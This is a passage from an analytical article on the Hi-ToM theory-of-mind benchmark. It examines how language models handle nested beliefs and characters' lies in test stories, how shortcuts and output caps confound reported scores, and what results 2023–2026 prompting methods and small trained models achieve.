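A model that answered every order-1 question correctly and gave the same answers at order 4 would score 22.2% there. A score slightly above 20% at order 4 is therefore no evidence that a model can nest four beliefs. As one would expect, GPT-4 was more accurate when both orders had the same correct answer.

This habit can produce a lying gap even in a model that never works out a nested belief. Suppose a model gets all the order-1 answers about the pear right and repeats them at order 2, so it answers "Where does Emma think Charlotte thinks the pear is?" with what Charlotte thinks. Without any messages, it gets 13 of the 20 possible order-2 questions right (65%). Aiden's public claim that the pear is in the blue drawer leaves this number at 13, because everyone who believes him also knows who else does. If Isabella then lies privately to Charlotte, the number falls to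 10 (50%), because three of the others do not know that Charlotte has changed her mind.

In a one-chapter story without messages, repeating the order-1 answer is correct at least half the time at order 2, because a character who left later has seen everything the other saw. The benchmark's figure is only 30.9%, so repetition must work much less often in longer stories, in stories with lies, or in both, unless He and colleagues counted only some of the stories. They do not give separate figures for the two halves, so it is unclear how much repetition contributed to GPT-4's gap.

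On three-chapter stories, GPT-4 also favoured the first and last containers mentioned, doing better when one of them was the correct answer than when the answer was a container in between. Messages come at the end of a chapter, so the last container mentioned in a story with lies is often one named in a lie. Favouring that container helps when the question is about someone who believed the lie and hurts when it is about someone who did not hear it. In the carrot story, for example, the last container is the one Hannah names in her private lie to Charlotte, and it is the wrong answer to the order-4 question.

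### What GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got wrong

To find out why the models failed, He and colleagues read 300 answers with explanations, half from GPT-4 and half from GPT-3.5, and sorted the errors into five types.

- **Insufficient reasoning depth:** the model skips steps and answers a simpler question.
- **Commonsense errors:** it draws a conclusion that makes no sense, such as that someone saw a move after leaving the room.
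- **Hallucinations:** it makes up facts.
- **Temporal ignorance:** it confuses the order of events.
- **Spurious causal inference:** it treats one thing as the reason for another when the two are unrelated.

Errors became more frequent as belief order rose. GPT-4 made far fewer errors of the last type than GPT-3.5 and hallucinated much less, but it still skipped steps and confused the order of events.

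The example of insufficient depth shows that GPT-4 can simplify a question without repeating the order-1 answer. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 named the place where Jack last saw it. Hi-ToM builds higher-order questions by adding names at the front, so the order-1 question on that story is about William, but GPT-4 kept Jack and dropped the other two names. The 72.4% figure includes this kind of error only when GPT-4's answer happens to match the order-1 answer, so GPT-4 may have simplified questions more often than the figure suggests.

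A model can make such errors even when it recognises how many beliefs a question contains. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) asked newer models only to identify the belief order of questions from Hi-ToM and other benchmarks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, and the models did equally well without the story. They could count the beliefs from the wording of the question, and the hard part was working out the answer.

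In one of the two examples that involve lying, Benjamin sees a cat, a distractor that nobody talks about. GPT-4 wrote that Benjamin might have lied about the cat to distract the others from his real plan. The prompt may have encouraged this, since every prompt includes the assumption that all characters tend to lie, even when the story has no messages. If that assumption confuses models, it can lower their scores in both halves, and the lying gap will not show it.

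In the other example, Carter sends Emma a private message, and GPT-4 reasoned that she had no reason to doubt it because nobody else could hear it. He et al. call this a spurious inference, because whether Emma believes Carter depends on which of them left later, not on who was listening. If this is the tomato story, Emma left first and Carter last, so she does believe him. In that case, GPT-4 reached the right conclusion about Emma for the wrong reason, and it would have received full credit on an order-1 question about her.

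None of the five error types is specific to lies, and He and colleagues do not break down the errors by whether the story contained messages, so their analysis cannot show which errors account for the lower scores on stories with lies. They also prompted the model to answer before explaining, so some of its explanations may have justified answers it had reached in another way.

### How to separate lies, length and belief order

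A better experiment would change only one line of a story. The pear story could have three versions that differ only in what the program writes about Aiden after everyone has left the room.

| Line about Aiden | Where Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin think the pear is | Where Aiden thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Aiden likes the blue drawer | blue suitcase | blue crate |
| Aiden publicly claims that the pear is in the blue crate | blue crate | blue crate |
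| Aiden publicly claims that the pear is in the blue drawer | blue drawer | blue crate |

All three versions have the same number of lines, moves and chapters. The difference in scores between the first two would measure how much harder a story becomes when characters learn something from a message. The difference between the last two would measure how much difficulty the lie adds, because the same three people believe Aiden in both, but he believes something else himself only in the last. Comparing versions of the same story would also remove the chance differences between stories that make the 2023 gap so uncertain.

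In this design, the lie introduces a new container, while the truthful message names one that the story has already mentioned, so the experiment should also include lies about familiar containers. It should leave out questions with two defensible answers, or give models the assumption needed to choose between them. Researchers could adapt the generator scripts on Hugging Face to produce all three versions.

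A partial analysis is possible with the existing stories. For each model, one could fit a regression, a formula that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × lie + c(length) + d(order) + u(story)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and lie is 1 for a story with messages and 0 for one without. The terms c and d allow a separate effect for each number of chapters and each belief order. The term u is a separate adjustment for each story, since a hard story can make all five of its questions harder. The coefficient b measures the effect of messages. If b were −0.2, for example, messages would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 45%. Adding a term for each combination of lie and belief order would test whether lies reduce accuracy more on higher-order questions.

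The data file from He and colleagues already labels every question with the values required for this formula. A researcher could also count the messages in the text and identify the sincere ones by comparing each message with the last place where its speaker saw the object. There may be too few sincere messages to compare reliably with lies, in which case the regression would measure the effect of messages in general, not lies.

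Researchers have since collected the model answers needed to separate the effect of lies from those of length and belief order, but they have not published that analysis. Sarangi and colleagues tested four models on Hi-ToM and averaged the scores across stories with and without messages. Gong and colleagues break down the scores of nine newer models by belief order but not by lies.

The 600 published questions would in any case be too few to measure a gap of this size well. If the true gap were five points, from 60% to 55%, a test would need about 1,500 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if the questions share stories. Comparing matched versions of the same story should take fewer questions. Lu and colleagues have shown that it is practical to generate 3,000 new questions with Hi-ToM's original script, but they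 used most of them to train models.

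## How models of 2025 and 2026 score on Hi-ToM

In 2023, GPT-4 answered about 59% of Hi-ToM's questions correctly. By mid-2026, two newer models scored above 90% when asked to reason step by step, and two reached 100% with a method that works out each character's view of the story in turn. The papers reporting these scores average over stories with and without messages, so they don't show whether the lying gap, about five points on average in 2023, has changed.

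### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Gong and colleagues compared reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary models that do so only if prompted. Their nine models include some close pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning. All nine date from 2024 or 2025 and now have successors. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

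| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 74.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 73.1 | 46.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 69.4 |
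| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 100 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary mode | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 85.0 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary mode | 84.6 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 55.8 |

At order 1, every reasoning model beats the ordinary model from the same family. At order 4, only o3 and Qwen3-32B still do, and R1 trails V3 by 41 points.

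V3's scores hardly change between orders 1 and 4. A model that answered order-4 questions with the correct order-1 answer would score only about 22%, so that shortcut alone can't explain V3's 61%. R1 and the smaller Qwen3 in reasoning mode score close to 22% at order 4, but this doesn't show that they were repeating their order-1 answers.

The scores for ordinary models appear to combine results from two kinds of prompt. Nearly all the percentages fit 240 prompts per order, twice the number of distinct questions, as if each model had received every question once with a request for the answer alone and once with a request for reasoning. Gong and colleagues separately report that V3 scored 66.5% without step-by-step prompting and 72.3% with it, which average to 69.4%, the figure in the table. Qwen3-32B's two scores in ordinary mode, 52.5% and 64.7%, also average to its figure in the table.

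An ordinary model that reasons briefly does nearly as well as a reasoning model. V3 scores within three points of o3, and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off scores within four points of its result with the mode on. In 2023, GPT-4 gained less than two points when prompted to explain its answer, but it had to give the answer first. The sample prompt that Gong and colleagues print puts the analysis before the answer.

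### Long answers and the output limit

The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. R1's errors also came mostly in long responses, with a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged thinking is harmful on difficult theory-of-mind questions.

But the researchers also capped each response at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. English text usually runs to four or five characters per token, so the cap would cut a response off between about 8,200 and 10,200 characters, which is where R1's errors cluster. R1 writes its chain of thought before its answer, so a response cut off at that length would contain no final answer and would presumably count as wrong. The cap would also explain why the errors cluster, because all responses that would have run longer would end at about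 the same length.

A plausible number of cut-off responses could produce R1's low score. Suppose R1 would answer 72.3% of the questions correctly if it had enough room, the same share as V3 with step-by-step prompting. Cutting off 24% of its responses at random would reduce its score to 54.9%, and the cut-off responses would make up a little over half of its errors.

Some follow-up experiments also fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped the smaller Qwen3 after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Stopping there guarantees that the model answers before it reaches the cap, though the researchers take the gain as evidence that less thinking is better. For the larger Qwen3, the best limit on thinking was 2,000 tokens, which leaves just enough room under the cap to name an option.

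The paper's own remedy, Slow-to-Fast, interrupts a model once it has written "wait" three times, a sign that it is rechecking its work. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%, but raised Qwen3-32B's only from 68.0% to 68.2%. The published pseudo-code stops generation at the maximum length and returns the text produced so far, and the paper does not discuss responses that lack an answer.

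It is less clear why o3's score fell from 83.8% to 69.3% at higher effort. OpenAI does not disclose o3's chain of thought, so the researchers could not measure its length. OpenAI's output limit normally counts these hidden tokens, so a cap would cut off more responses at higher effort. Cutting off an additional 17% would account for the whole fall, but the paper does not specify whether the cap applied to o3.

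Truncation is probably not the full explanation. Harder questions lead models to write more and make more mistakes, so long responses would be wrong more often even without a cap. The researchers also read wrong answers and found real errors in the reasoning. But they could easily test the role of truncation by counting the responses with no final answer or by repeating the experiment with a much higher cap. Without such a check, their results are weak evidence that thinking longer makes a model worse.

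The same doubt applies to the researchers' finding that the two modes of Qwen3-32B succeed on different questions. Of the 240 order-4 prompts, both modes got 58 right, only the reasoning mode got another 49 right, and only the ordinary mode got another 39 right. The researchers interpret this as complementary strengths, but some of those 39 could also be questions on which the reasoning mode ran out of tokens.

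### Taking away the fifteen options

Reasoning models did better when Gong and colleagues removed the answer options and asked for the container directly. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and the smaller Qwen3's score in reasoning mode rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. The same Qwen3's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0% in ordinary mode.

The researchers call this an "option matching shortcut". In an example they print, a model given the options searches for reasons to choose one of them instead of working through the story. "Distraction" would be a more accurate term, at least for the reasoning models, because a shortcut usually makes a test easier and here the options lowered the scores. A model that checks each option has fifteen containers to consider, many of them absent from the story.

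That checking also makes responses longer. If removing the options shortens them, scores will rise because fewer responses reach the 2,048-token cap. The paper does not compare response lengths with and without options. Its second remedy, Think-to-Match, hides the options until the model has to choose, but it also interrupts long thinking, as Slow-to-Fast does, so it does not separate the two explanations either.

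### How RecToM builds one view inside another

RecToM, the prompting method of Lei and colleagues, breaks a nested question into smaller steps. Take the question of where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is:

1. A language model turns each line of the story into facts that become true or stop being true. When Emma moves the pear, the fact that it is in the red treasure chest goes and the fact that it is in the blue suitcase replaces it. Aiden's claim goes on record as an event but changes no facts about the pear.
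2. RecToM builds Emma's view of the story. It keeps the facts she can observe while she is in the room. After she leaves, it carries her last known facts forward until she observes something that changes them.
3. It builds Charlotte's view in the same way, but starts from Emma's view instead of the full story.
4. It looks up the pear in the last state of this inner view.

Emma last saw the pear in the blue suitcase, while Charlotte was still in the room. As far as Emma knows, nobody moves it again, so she thinks Charlotte also leaves believing it is in the suitcase. Both then hear Aiden claim that it is in the blue drawer, and the answer changes to the blue drawer, which is correct under Hi-ToM's trust rule.

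Two formulas describe the bookkeeping. The first updates the facts of the story:

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ \ removed facts) ∪ added facts

Here sₜ is the set of facts after line t. For a message, both the removed and the added facts are empty, so the state stays the same. The second gives a character's view, bₜ:

bₜ = sₜ if the character can observe the state at line t

bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, eₜ) otherwise

The function f revises a character's belief if the character observes the event eₜ and otherwise keeps the previous belief. For an inner character, sₜ comes from the outer character's view. An ordinary program applies the first formula, while the language model reads the story, infers what each character can observe and revises beliefs after a message.

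### The missing trust rule

RecToM's users have to supply the rules about messages. For Hi-ToM, one prompt determines who hears each message. The printed prompt for revising a belief then instructs the model to update the character's state with an object's location if an event contains one. It makes no exception for a lying speaker or for a listener who left after the speaker.

Applied literally to the pear story, this instruction gives the right order-1 answers for Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin. But it gives wrong answers for the other two characters, because Aiden would believe his own lie, and Isabella would believe it even though she left after him.

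Lei and colleagues print shortened prompts and refer readers to their code for the full ones. The full prompts presumably include the trust rule, since RecToM could hardly match Hi-ToM's answers on stories with lies without it.

### Scores with and without RecToM

In June 2026, Lei and colleagues reported results for four models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each order. The table compares the models' percentage scores with RecToM and with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

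| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | All, step by step | All, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 88.75 | 60 | 68.75 | 71.25 | 77.75 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 83.75 | 92.25 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 95 | 88.75 | 83.75 | 85 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 100 | 93.75 | 65 | 62.5 | 58.75 | 76 | 99.5 |

The columns for individual orders show step-by-step prompting only. With RecToM, no model fell below 97.5% at any order.

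Even without RecToM, two of these models answer more than 80% of order-4 questions correctly, compared with above 20% for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-5.4 does surprisingly badly for such a recent model, scoring below o3 at its lowest effort setting. This may be because it wrote very little. It used about 600 tokens per question, compared with 1,100 for Gemini 3 Flash. If that count includes the prompt, which averages about 450 tokens in Hi-ToM, GPT-5.4 wrote only about 150. The rise in its score from order 2 to order 4 could be chance, because each score is based on 80 questions and has a standard error of about five points.

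Simpler methods achieve part of RecToM's improvement. SimToM first asks the model to keep only the events the relevant characters know about, then asks the question. This raised GPT-5.4's score to 89.75%. TimeToM, which gives each character a timeline of beliefs, raised GPT-5.4's score to 90.25% but lowered Qwen3.5's from 90.5% to 85.25%.

Lei and colleagues also removed parts of RecToM to see which ones mattered. When they kept building one view inside another, step by step, but replaced the lists of facts with a running history of observed events, GPT-5.4 still scored 93%. Building the nested views therefore accounts for about 15 points of its gain, and the lists of facts add seven. When the language model, rather than a fixed program, updated the lists, no model's score fell by more than 1.5 points.

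RecToM uses many tokens, about 6,600 per question for GPT-5.4. The results show no sign that more reasoning effort lowers scores. GPT-5.4 scored 100% at low, medium and high effort, and Gemini 3 Flash rose slightly, from 97.25% to 98.5%. These results do not directly test the decline in o3, because RecToM divides each question into small tasks and the researchers did not vary the effort for ordinary prompting.

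### Whether the 400 questions include lies

Lei and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 400 questions or report how many concern stories with messages, but at least 100 must. Hi-ToM has 120 distinct questions at each order, and 60 of them are about stories without messages, so any choice of 80 different questions at each order includes at least 20 about stories with messages. A random choice would include about 200 in all.

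The paper contains other signs that messages were present. The sample prompt for revising beliefs uses a public claim that a lettuce is in a green bathtub. Two rival methods, SymbolicToM and AutoToM, scored 69.75% and 73.75% with GPT-5.4, below ordinary step-by-step prompting. Lei and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulty with Hi-ToM's communication events.

If all 400 questions were different, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 with RecToM answered at least 100 questions about stories with messages without error. At least 60 of these were at order 2 or above, where the prompt's assumptions do not always determine one answer. If the assumptions leave the answer open as often as they do for the pear, about 20 of the 60 questions had no single determined answer, and RecToM still matched the answer key on all of them.

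That suggests the key follows a consistent rule, and that RecToM's full prompts contain the rule or lead the models to it. The prompts might even show whether Aiden is supposed to think Isabella believes him. But the agreement is weaker evidence that the key's answers are the only reasonable ones. The researchers don't say whether they settled their rules before testing these questions. If they adjusted the rules to match the key, they could have reached 100% whichever interpretation the key uses.

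### Decompose-ToM and the cost of comparing papers

Decompose-ToM, the story-shortening method that Sarangi and colleagues published in January 2025, also handles one character at a time but doesn't build lists of facts. GPT-4o's results with it show how much the method matters at higher orders.

| Method with GPT-4o | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.0% | 40.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
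| Step by step | 74.2% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| SimToM | 75.0% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| Decompose-ToM | 76.7% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

With GPT-4o, Decompose-ToM scores barely higher than step-by-step prompting at order 1 but nearly twice as high at order 4. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, it averaged only about one point above SimToM.

The method handles messages in two stages. While shortening the story, the model keeps only the messages that the character heard. It applies the trust rule at the end, when it answers as the last character named in the question. The final prompt states that rule and adds that messages do not change events the characters have already observed.

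Sarangi and colleagues also edited the stories. Hi-ToM's original text mentions that an object is in a suitcase but not which room the suitcase is in, so they added the room at the beginning. They don't report separate scores for stories with messages, so it is unclear whether the edits or the method helped more with one kind of story than the other.

Comparing scores from different papers can't show the size of the lying gap either. GPT-4o averaged 45% over the first two rows of the table. Gong and colleagues report that it averaged 51% on the same four orders, with apparently the same mix of prompts. This six-point difference is larger than the average lying gap in 2023.

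### Small models that receive solved questions

An October 2026 paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gives overall Hi-ToM scores for three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4%, Qwen-2.5-7B 40.7% and GPT-oss-20B 32.6%. Each model's answer was whichever of the fifteen options it assigned the highest probability. This method probably understates the ability of GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model that could not write out its reasoning.

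The researchers then added up to four solved questions about the same story to the prompt. Llama and Qwen both reached about 60%, while GPT-oss rose only to 39.5%. In another condition, the researchers used the solved questions to adjust a small set of extra weights before each test question. GPT-oss did better this way, at 47.3%, while Llama reached 54.4% and Qwen did not improve. Training the extra weights on the story without the answers helped none of the three.

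Solved questions about the same story can reveal part of the answer. If a solved question gives the answer that Charlotte thinks the pear is in the blue drawer, this shows that she believed Aiden, so the model no longer has to apply the trust rule to her. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* acknowledges that the solved questions may supply relevant facts. Solved questions about other stories would better test whether the examples help a model understand the task.

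### Newer models on a different test

A brief search found no Hi-ToM scores for GPT-6 or the latest Claude models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) tests some of these models, but on its own benchmark, HopToM. HopToM's questions go up to order 5, and its scenarios include deception, misperception and information that arrives late.

HopToM's designers choose the beliefs they want to test before writing the stories. For every question, they identify the event in the story that supports each layer of belief, and they certify the question only if every layer affects the answer. Separate control questions cover cases where a layer doesn't affect the answer or where a simpler question has the same answer. This addresses a weakness in Hi-ToM, where models could answer some nested questions by ignoring a name.

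With direct prompting on the 1,000 certified questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 36.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 36.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 34.0%. GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 92% at order 1 to 36% at order 5. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 92.25% on Hi-ToM, so a high score there does not guarantee a high score on every test of nested belief. However, its Hi-ToM score came from step-by-step prompting, which alone could account for some of the gap between its two scores.

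### What is known about the lying gap today

Of the papers with Hi-ToM scores discussed here, only the original one separates stories with lies from those without.

| Paper | Scores by belief order | Scores with and without lies |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2023 | yes | yes |
| Sarangi and colleagues, 2025 | yes | no, averages both |
| Gong and colleagues, 2026 | yes | no |
| Lei and colleagues, 2026 | yes | no |
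| *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026 | no | no |

The search found no such comparison in other papers, though one may exist. Until one is found, the lying gap of current models is unknown, and the overall scores only limit how large it could be. Gemini 3 Flash made 31 errors on its 400 questions with step-by-step prompting. If half the questions were about stories with messages and all the errors were on that half, its lying gap would be 15.5 points. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5.4, which made 89 errors, would have a gap of 44.5 points. Both gaps could also be zero or negative.

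## Whether a correct answer requires modelling why the listener believes the message

Suppose a model answers every Hi-ToM question about lies correctly. One might argue that it must then understand why the listeners believe what they hear. For the pear story, the argument goes like this:

1. Without messages, a character thinks the pear is where she last saw it, so a model can answer by finding that place.
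2. A lie makes this shortcut fail. Emma last saw the pear in the blue suitcase, but after Aiden's public claim she thinks it is in the blue drawer.
3. Emma believes Aiden because he left the workshop after her and may have seen more than she did. Isabella left after Aiden, so she does not believe him.
4. A model that answers "blue drawer" for Emma and "red treasure chest" for Isabella must therefore have worked out what each of them knows and why only Emma trusts Aiden.

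Steps 1 to 3 are true of Hi-ToM, but step 4 does not follow, because a different shortcut gives the same answers.

### Comparing two exits

A model could check whether the speaker left the room later than the character in the question. If so, it copies the place named in the message. If not, it copies the place where the character last saw the object. This rule gives the right answer for all five characters in the pear story, including Aiden, who falls under the second case because he is the speaker.

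Suppose one of five characters, picked at random, makes a false public claim. Answering with the last place each character saw the object is right for three of the five on average, and so is repeating the claim for everyone except the speaker. A score well above 60% on such questions therefore shows that a model combines the message with the order in which the characters left.

A correct answer does not show that the model connects the order of exits with what anyone could have seen. Every Hi-ToM prompt states the trust rule, and a model can follow it as an arbitrary instruction, just as it could follow a rule that characters trust anyone whose name comes later in the alphabet. RecToM's near-perfect scores, for instance, depend on its users supplying rules about messages.

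One way to tell the difference would be to change what the characters could see while keeping the order of exits the same. The prompt would have to replace the trust rule with the reason for it, which is that people believe someone with more recent information.

| Change to the pear story | Emma's belief if the model compares exits | Emma's belief if it considers who has seen more |
|---|---|---|
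| None | blue drawer | blue drawer |
| Aiden falls asleep before Emma leaves and wakes only to walk out, and Emma knows this | blue drawer | blue suitcase |
| Emma watches the workshop on a camera until everyone has left | blue drawer | red treasure chest |

Hi-ToM has no stories like the last two. In its stories, a character who leaves later has always seen more, so its questions cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

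### What nested questions add

A defender of the argument could reply that nested questions are harder to answer this way. To say where Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is, a model has to apply the trust rule using only what Isabella knows about Emma.

In Hi-ToM, however, everyone knows the order in which the characters left. Comparing exits therefore gives the same result from every character's point of view, and points of view differ only in who saw or heard what. For one-chapter stories, this rule covers nested questions of any order:

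- Find the latest message that all the characters named in the question heard or spoke, and whose speaker left after the last character named. If there is one, copy the place it names.
- Otherwise, answer with the place where the object was when the first of the named characters left.

This rule correctly answers all 13 clear order-2 questions about the pear and the order-4 question about the carrot. It never models one person's view inside another's. An order-4 question only adds names to the list of people who must have heard the message.

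Lies can be easier to handle in deeper questions. Only two characters know about a private lie, so a question that names three different characters always includes someone who doesn't know about it. If the listener believes the lie, it changes the answer to one of the five possible questions at order 1 and one of the 20 at order 2. It changes no answers at orders 3 and 4, so a model can ignore it there.

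The reply is partly right about order 2. To answer order 2 questions about private lies correctly, a model must track who heard each lie, which is part of the listener's evidence. But it does not have to model why a listener would trust someone who left later.

### A rule that ignores messages

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that a much cruder rule gets 95% of Hi-ToM questions right overall and 99% at orders 3 and 4. The rule is to answer with the place where the object was when the "outermost" character left.

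This is hard to reconcile with the lies in the messages. If lies changed two fifths of the answers to belief questions on stories with messages, a rule that ignores messages could not score above 84% overall. Zhong and colleagues do not give separate scores for stories with lies. They may have tested the rule mostly on stories without messages, or the messages may change fewer answers than estimated here.

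The rule's wording is also a problem. If the outermost character is the first one named in the question, the rule gives the right answer to only 13 of the 20 order-2 questions about the pear, even before Aiden speaks. For "Where does Isabella think Emma thinks the pear is?", it gives the red treasure chest, where the pear was when Isabella left, but Emma had last seen it in the blue suitcase. The rule would work much better if it used the named character who left first.

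### Small models that learn the answers

Lu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to find out whether tests like Hi-ToM require explicit reasoning about beliefs. The training set contained 2,000 new Hi-ToM questions, none above order 3, and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. They kept 600 new order-4 questions for testing.

The models were trained in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, and a program rewards those that end in the correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the correct answer without reasoning.

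| Model | Training | New order-4 questions | Original Hi-ToM, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | none | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | supervised fine-tuning | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 28.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | none | 46.2% | 69.0% |

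The smallest model must have learned to handle lies as well. After supervised fine-tuning, it made 114 errors on the 600 original questions. Even if all of them were on stories with messages, it got 62% of the questions about those stories right, compared with 56% for GPT-4's direct answers in 2023. Lu and colleagues left the trust rule out of their prompts, so the model had to learn from the answers when to copy a message.

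Reinforcement learning made the smaller models write much less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on the original benchmark rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and give an example in which Ella leaves while a tomato is in the red envelope, and others then move it several times. Benjamin, who last saw the tomato in the blue bathtub, privately tells Ella that it is there. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is.

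The answer is the red envelope, because Gracie and William know nothing about the message. The smallest model got this right, but its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from its instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model was also right, but it wrongly claimed that Benjamin had last seen the tomato in the envelope. (Benjamin's message is out of date but sincere, so this is another Hi-ToM message that is not a lie.)

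A model that gives a short response may still be taking beliefs into account, because it can do some of the reasoning internally before writing its first word. Written reasoning can also be rated highly even when many of the answers are wrong. On order-4 questions, GPT-4.1 rated DeepSeek-V3's reasoning at 0.83 out of 1 and that of a trained 7-billion-parameter model at 0.72, but DeepSeek-V3 got 59% of the answers right and the trained model got 94.5%.

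GPT-4o-mini scored 30.5% on the order-4 questions by itself and 92% when Lu and colleagues gave it that model's reasoning. With the final sentence of the reasoning removed, it scored 77%. In the tomato example, however, the reasoning names the red envelope several times before its last sentence, so GPT-4o-mini may have copied the answer from there.

Later results suggest that small models do not always learn Hi-ToM this easily. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with the same family of models, but their 0.5-billion-parameter model reached only 10% on Hi-ToM and their 7-billion-parameter model 46%. The models trained on fewer Hi-ToM prompts (720) and had to choose from fifteen options instead of naming the container. Before training, the smallest model scored 1.5%, well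 below the 6.7% expected from guessing, so it probably struggled with the answer format. Even reasoning models have done worse on Hi-ToM with the options than without them.

Oh and colleagues got better results when the model had to write an if-then rule before its answer, with the 7-billion-parameter model scoring 57%. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, not on whether the rule made sense. In one story, Jackson leaves a cellar before someone moves the corn. The smallest model correctly answered that Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is still in the blue treasure chest. But its rule was that Jackson believes the corn is there if he "made no movements and stayed in the cellar for 1 minute".

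### Why deeper questions can become easier

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different belief orders in Hi-ToM. Before training, the model did worse on higher-order questions. After training on orders 1 to 3, it did best at order 4, which it had not been trained on. They conclude that the model had learned patterns in the stories that predict the answers better at higher orders.

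They do not identify the pattern, but the structure of the stories suggests one. In a one-chapter story without messages, the answer depends only on which of the characters named in the question leaves first. An order-4 question names four of the five characters, so it usually includes the first character to leave the story. A model could therefore usually answer correctly by ignoring the names and always giving the object's location when the first character left.

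The first column of scores below gives how often this would work if each character moved the object half the time, nobody put it back, and all the names in a question differed. The other columns give the scores that Sarangi and Salam report.

| Order | "Where it was at the first exit" | Model before training | Trained only on order 4 | Trained on orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 65.8% | 35.0% | 73.3% |
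| 2 | 61% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 78% | 29.2% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 34.2% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

The model trained only on order 4 scores within nine points of this shortcut at every order. Training also nearly halved its score at order 1, as one would expect if its answers no longer depended on which character the question names. The calculation leaves out lies and longer stories, so the close match could be partly luck. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 does much better at order 1, so it must have learned more than this shortcut.

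The model probably learned something about messages too. Its percentage scores are consistent with 120 questions at each order, the same number as in the published benchmark. If these are the published questions, 60 of those at order 4 are about stories with messages. The model made seven errors at that order, so it answered at least 53 of the 60 correctly. It could have done this either by using the rule that compares exits or by reasoning about trust.

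This also weakens Lu and colleagues' order-4 test as evidence of generalization. A model trained on orders 1 to 3 needs no new skill at order 4 if the same shortcut works better there. Zhong and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a model on Hi-ToM. It scored 89.5% at orders 1 and 2 and more than 95% at orders 3 and 4, though its reasoning was incoherent.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

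A model that has learned to reason about beliefs should also improve on other tests of belief. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of their model, one for each combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, using 900 examples from each dataset. In FANToM, characters join and leave a conversation, and miss what the others say while they are away.

The training excluded two kinds of test. OpenToM has longer stories, written by a language model, about characters who move objects. FANToM's list questions ask for all the characters who know a fact or could answer a question about it, whereas the FANToM questions used in training offer two possible answers.

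| Trained on | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | FANToM, two answers | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, step-by-step prompt | 44.4% | 57.5% | 27.0% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
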